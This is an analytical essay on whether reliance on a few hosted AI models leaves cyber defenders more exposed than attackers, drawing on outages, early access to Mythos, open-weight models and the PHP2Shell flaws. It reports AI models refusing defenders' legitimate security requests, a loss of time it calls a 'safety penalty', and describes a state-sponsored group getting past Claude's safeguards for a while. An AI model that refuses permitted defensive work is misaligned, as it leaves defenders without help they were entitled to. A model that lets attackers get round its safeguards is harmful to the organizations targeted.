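Worries about shared dependence long predate language models. Microsoft Windows made up about 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002, and worms such as Slammer spread quickly because so many machines had the same flaw. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) compared this to planting a single crop. They argued that spare machines protect against random faults, but that protecting against an attack that works on every machine requires different kinds of machines. A trade group that had campaigned against Microsoft published the report, but the reasoning doesn't depend on who published it.

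The comparison between Windows and hosted AI only partly works. A flaw in Windows let a worm into every machine that had it, but losing a hosted model only slows the defender's response. The attacker still needs a stolen password or an unpatched flaw to get in.

Shared blind spots are a closer example of how dependence can favor attackers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a company that uses one model to write, defend and test its code. A flaw that the model tends to overlook can get past all three stages, and attackers can buy access to the same model to look for what it misses. Using a second provider may help less than expected. The paper cites evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models improve.

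Variety can also weaken security. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) found in simulations that mixing software improves a network's security only if the alternatives are good enough. Adding a second model to a SOC without testing it probably carries the same risk.

### Why dependence might favor attackers

The modern argument has three steps:

1. Attackers can use any model they like, including one with no safeguards.
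2. Company policy and purchasing rules restrict defenders to a few approved hosted models.
3. One refusal policy, outage or government order can therefore weaken many defenders at once, while attackers carry on.

Cisco Talos calls the time defenders lose when AI models refuse their requests a "safety penalty" and says the adversary "pays none of this penalty". Campbell and colleagues expect attackers' advantage to grow as both sides use AI agents, because attackers can choose models that don't refuse, while organizations' rules keep defenders on models that do.

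### Can attackers use any model?

Attackers can use any open-weight model, and the best are now only months behind the leading hosted ones. A serious criminal group can easily afford to run one, since renting a large enough server costs perhaps $32 an hour. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes this warning to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep strong hacking abilities from attackers.

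Attackers also want the best tools, and those are hosted. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organizations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic banned the group's accounts as it found them, over about ten days. The group got past the safeguards for a while, but it depended on a provider that could detect it and cut it off. Talos says that state-sponsored attackers moved to their own models after such bans, but it cites no evidence. If they did, they probably had to accept a weaker model and do more of the work themselves.

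Providers can reject customers, block requests and keep logs for investigators. Lohn doubts how well these measures can work, because a provider with a huge number of users can't examine them all closely, and a rejected user can go to a less scrupulous company. The safeguards will therefore probably slow casual attackers more than determined ones.

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) tests a related idea, that restricting the strongest models keeps dangerous abilities rare. In its experiments, an AI system found all nine target flaws with help from expert-built software and instructions, and none when it worked autonomously. Most attackers lack that expertise, but the paper argues that governments worry mainly about states and organized criminals, who can hire experts, and that anyone can copy such a system once someone publishes it. It concludes that restrictions delay particular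 attacks on particular products. That seems right, and a delay of a few months can be valuable if defenders use the time.

The first step is true of capable attackers who are willing to run their own model, but not of all attackers, because those who rely on a hosted model can lose it too. On June 12, anyone who had been misusing Fable lost access when the defenders did.

### Are defenders limited to a few models?

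Defenders do have more rules to follow than attackers. Lohn gives the example of a classified network, where a defender needs official approval to install a new AI tool but an intruder doesn't. Many companies also require responders to get permission before wiping an infected computer. If a SOC loses access to its model on a Friday night, its lawyers and purchasing staff may not approve another until Monday.

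Organizations can loosen this restriction themselves. They can approve a fallback in advance, and Lohn suggests writing approvals that automatically cover new versions of a product. Some already have more choice, since about a third of the practitioners in Bromiley's survey used open-source tools.

Defenders may not need the best model. Phil Venables, a former security chief at Google Cloud, told Axios that companies without access to Mythos could run GPT, Claude Opus or Gemini on their code and still find "a ton of vulnerabilities" (*Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks*). This is good advice for finding flaws, but it doesn't help much with refusals, because those models are hosted too.

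Defenders also have advantages that don't depend on a provider. They choose how to set up their networks, can record almost anything that happens on them, and can keep backups. Lohn cites a warning from Rob Joyce, who once ran the hacking team at the US National Security Agency. Joyce said his team often knew a network better than the people who built it, because it studied the technology actually in use. A SOC without an accurate list of its own machines loses much of the advantage of controlling its network, whatever model it uses.

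### Does one loss weaken many defenders at once?

Defenders who share a provider lose access at the same time, even if their average loss is no higher. Suppose 100 hospitals each lose their hosted model 1% of the time. If they use unrelated providers, about one hospital is without a model at a typical moment. If they all use the same provider, all 100 are without a model 1% of the time, and none is the rest of the time.

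The shared loss is still more dangerous. One hospital in trouble can send patients elsewhere and call an outside response firm, but neither may be possible when all 100 are in trouble. An attacker can also learn about a shared loss from the news or a public status page, while a single hospital's loss is usually private.

Attackers need to prepare in advance to exploit that knowledge, because most outages end within a couple of hours, which isn't long enough to plan and carry out a campaign. An intruder already inside a network could use the time, and a withdrawal lasting weeks would give other attackers a chance to act. Nobody appears to have published a case of attackers timing a campaign to the loss of a hosted model, though probably few people have looked.

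The number of providers is also a poor guide to the danger, since two that share a cloud or data center can fail together. Refusals, however, usually hit defenders one at a time, because they affect whichever team is submitting attack material. The third step applies best to withdrawals, long outages and a compromised provider.

### How much is early access worth?

The strongest reply to the asymmetry argument is that providers can give defenders the best models first. Anthropic did this in April with Mythos Preview, which it initially limited to what IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls "a few major technology companies". The value of this head start depends on what Mythos Preview could do that other models couldn't.

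Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and combined about 15 tests into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). Most of the tests measured how well a model can write an exploit, a working attack on a known flaw, and only one was explicitly about defense. The review is therefore good evidence of a jump in attacking ability, but it can't show how much faster the model would make a security operations center (SOC).

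The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Twenty-one large organizations reported 142% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline in April, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Epoch AI thought Mythos's practical advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws were serious. Both save time for the people who check reports, which matters because checking and patching are defenders' slowest steps.

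Epoch concluded that if such models became widely available, defenders would have to patch much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. Such models have now largely become available, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is about as good as Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks and anyone has been able to download it since November. Anthropic's first partners therefore had about a seven-month lead over attackers with open-weight models. The lead helped companies that installed patches during that time, but a utility that didn't would have gained almost nothing from it.

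On August 27, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organizations published an open letter warning of a "limited window" to improve defenses, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*. It had more than 100 signatories that day, and TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* later put the number at more than 150, including Hugging Face.

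OpenAI's letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* asks AI companies to provide model access, money and hands-on help, especially to critical services with small budgets. It asks governments to speed up trusted-access programs, and every organization to fix its worst weaknesses first. It sensibly recommends cheaper models for broad coverage and the most advanced ones for the hardest problems, but it doesn't mention what defenders should do if they lose access. Several signatories sell the models they want more defenders to use, and following their advice without a fallback would make defenders more dependent on those companies. A hospital that gets its first capable model this way is still better off than a hospital without one.

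### How far do the basics go?

A lot of security doesn't depend on AI. Axios, citing Verizon's 2026 review of data breaches, reports that at least one in five incidents hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees, and that about a quarter of those attacks exploited a software flaw. Stronger sign-ins and tighter limits on what each account can reach would stop many of the rest, and these defenses work just as well when a model is down.

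In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Johnson (2026) quotes several security experts who think established controls can largely contain the threat from AI. One of them, Matt Hartman, a former senior official at the US cybersecurity agency, recommends monitoring AI agents and restricting what they are allowed to do. The experts were mainly answering fears of AI systems escaping human control, so their comments are only indirect evidence about dependence on providers. Their general point about established controls still applies, because if an intruder can't get from a receptionist's computer to the patient records, it matters less whether the SOC takes six hours or 48 to understand what happened.

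### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The best recent test of attackers' and defenders' speed came from PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers found several PHP bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they didn't seem exploitable. In 2026, a team at the security company Calif used AI to help turn two flaws into working attacks, together called PHP2Shell. They told the PHP Foundation, which spent months getting fixes to the largest web hosts before releasing them publicly on October 21.

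OpenAI's claim that advanced AI found the flaws before attackers did, reported in *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), is only partly right. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that PHP's maintainers already knew of the bug. AI's main contribution seems to have been showing that it was dangerous, which fits Epoch's finding that the big jump was in writing exploits. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers first tried to use the flaws on October 17, four days before the public fix. They may have stolen the details or found the flaws independently.

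Arghire describes mass activity soon after the release, while Whittaker saw no initial wave of mass break-ins. Both can be right, because many attempts can produce few successes. Whittaker attributes the absence of an initial wave to the secrecy around the fix and the difficulty of exploiting the flaws, but warns that many servers remain unpatched. By December the episode had been nicknamed "Black October", and Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the industry had overreacted. The absence of an initial wave doesn't settle that question, because the emergency effort may have prevented one.

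Concentration helped defenders here. A few large hosts run so many websites that the foundation could protect much of the web by notifying those companies. The servers that stayed exposed longest were mostly those that nobody manages centrally.

The episode is much weaker evidence about the effects of losing a model, because no major provider withdrew one that week. If one had, most website owners could still have installed the update. Teams trying to find out whether someone had broken in between October 17 and the day they patched would have struggled, because they would have had to search several days of logs for traces of an unfamiliar attack.

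### A race between attacker and defender

A simple example with illustrative numbers shows when a fallback changes the outcome. Suppose a SOC can contain an intrusion in 6 hours with its hosted model, 10 hours with a prepared fallback model, and 48 hours by hand. It loses the hosted model in 30% of incidents. The attacker needs 24 hours to reach the data and succeeds if the SOC has not contained the intrusion by then.

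With its hosted model, the SOC always wins because it needs 6 hours and the attacker needs 24. The model is unavailable 30% of the time, and without a fallback the SOC loses all of those races. A fallback prevents these losses, but if the attacker needs only 8 hours, the fallback is too slow and the SOC again loses 30% of races.

| Time the attacker needs | Races lost without a fallback | Races lost with a fallback |
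|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 100% | 100% |
| 8 hours | 30% | 30% |
| 24 hours | 30% | 0% |
| 72 hours | 0% | 0% |

The fallback changes the outcome only against attackers who need between 10 and 48 hours. Suppose 10% of attackers need less than 6 hours, 20% need 6 to 10, 50% need 10 to 48, and the remaining 20% need longer. Without a fallback, the SOC loses 10% + 0.3 × 70% = 31% of races. With one, it loses 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 16%, about half as many, and all of those losses are to attackers who need less than 10 hours.

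Faster attackers therefore give defenders less reason to prepare a slow fallback and more reason to prepare a quick one. Cutting the fallback's time from 10 hours to 7 would let defenders finish before the 8-hour attacker. No investigation will finish in time to stop the fastest attacks. The security company CrowdStrike found that in 2024 criminals took an average of 48 minutes to move from the first computer they broke into to another. Only automatic containment or good prevention can stop attackers moving that fast.

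The race also assumes that the SOC notices the break-in immediately. If the SOC takes 16 hours to notice, it finishes at hour 22 with the hosted model and hour 26 with the fallback. The 24-hour attacker then also beats a SOC using the fallback. For a team that usually discovers intrusions late, better detection may help more than a second model.

Attackers can also lose access to their model. If an attacker who normally needs 24 hours depends on the same hosted service as the SOC and needs 72 hours without it, the SOC wins even when working manually. If half of all attackers would be slowed this way, a SOC without a fallback loses 15% of races instead of 30%. This applies to outages and withdrawals that affect everyone, but not to a refusal that blocks only the defender.

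### What data would settle the question

The most useful number would be how much longer an investigation takes without the hosted model. A SOC could measure this without waiting for an attack by giving recorded intrusions to several teams and comparing how long each takes to find every affected machine. Some teams would use the hosted model, some the fallback, and some neither. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, although it would cost little more to run than an ordinary drill.

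Real incidents are harder to study because successful attacks are rare in any one organization. Suppose losing the model raises the chance of serious damage from 20% to 30%. Researchers would need about 290 incidents with the model and 290 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Insurers and regulators could collect that many if they asked on their incident forms which model the team used, whether and for how long it failed, and what the team did instead. Researchers would also have to compare similar attacks, since a severe intrusion is more likely to make the model refuse and to do serious damage anyway.

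Security companies that monitor thousands of networks could already check whether intrusions increase during outages by comparing the start times of attacks with providers' incident logs. An increase would suggest that attackers watch for outages. Finding no increase would be reassuring about short outages, but not about losses lasting weeks, because those have been too rare to measure.

It is hardest to find out which models attackers use. Providers know which accounts they ban but usually not where those users go next. Police who seize an attacker's machines can sometimes find out, and they could publish counts of the models they find without revealing anything about a case. If most serious attackers run their own models, losing a hosted model will usually hurt only the defender, but if most still depend on the same few providers, many losses will slow both sides.
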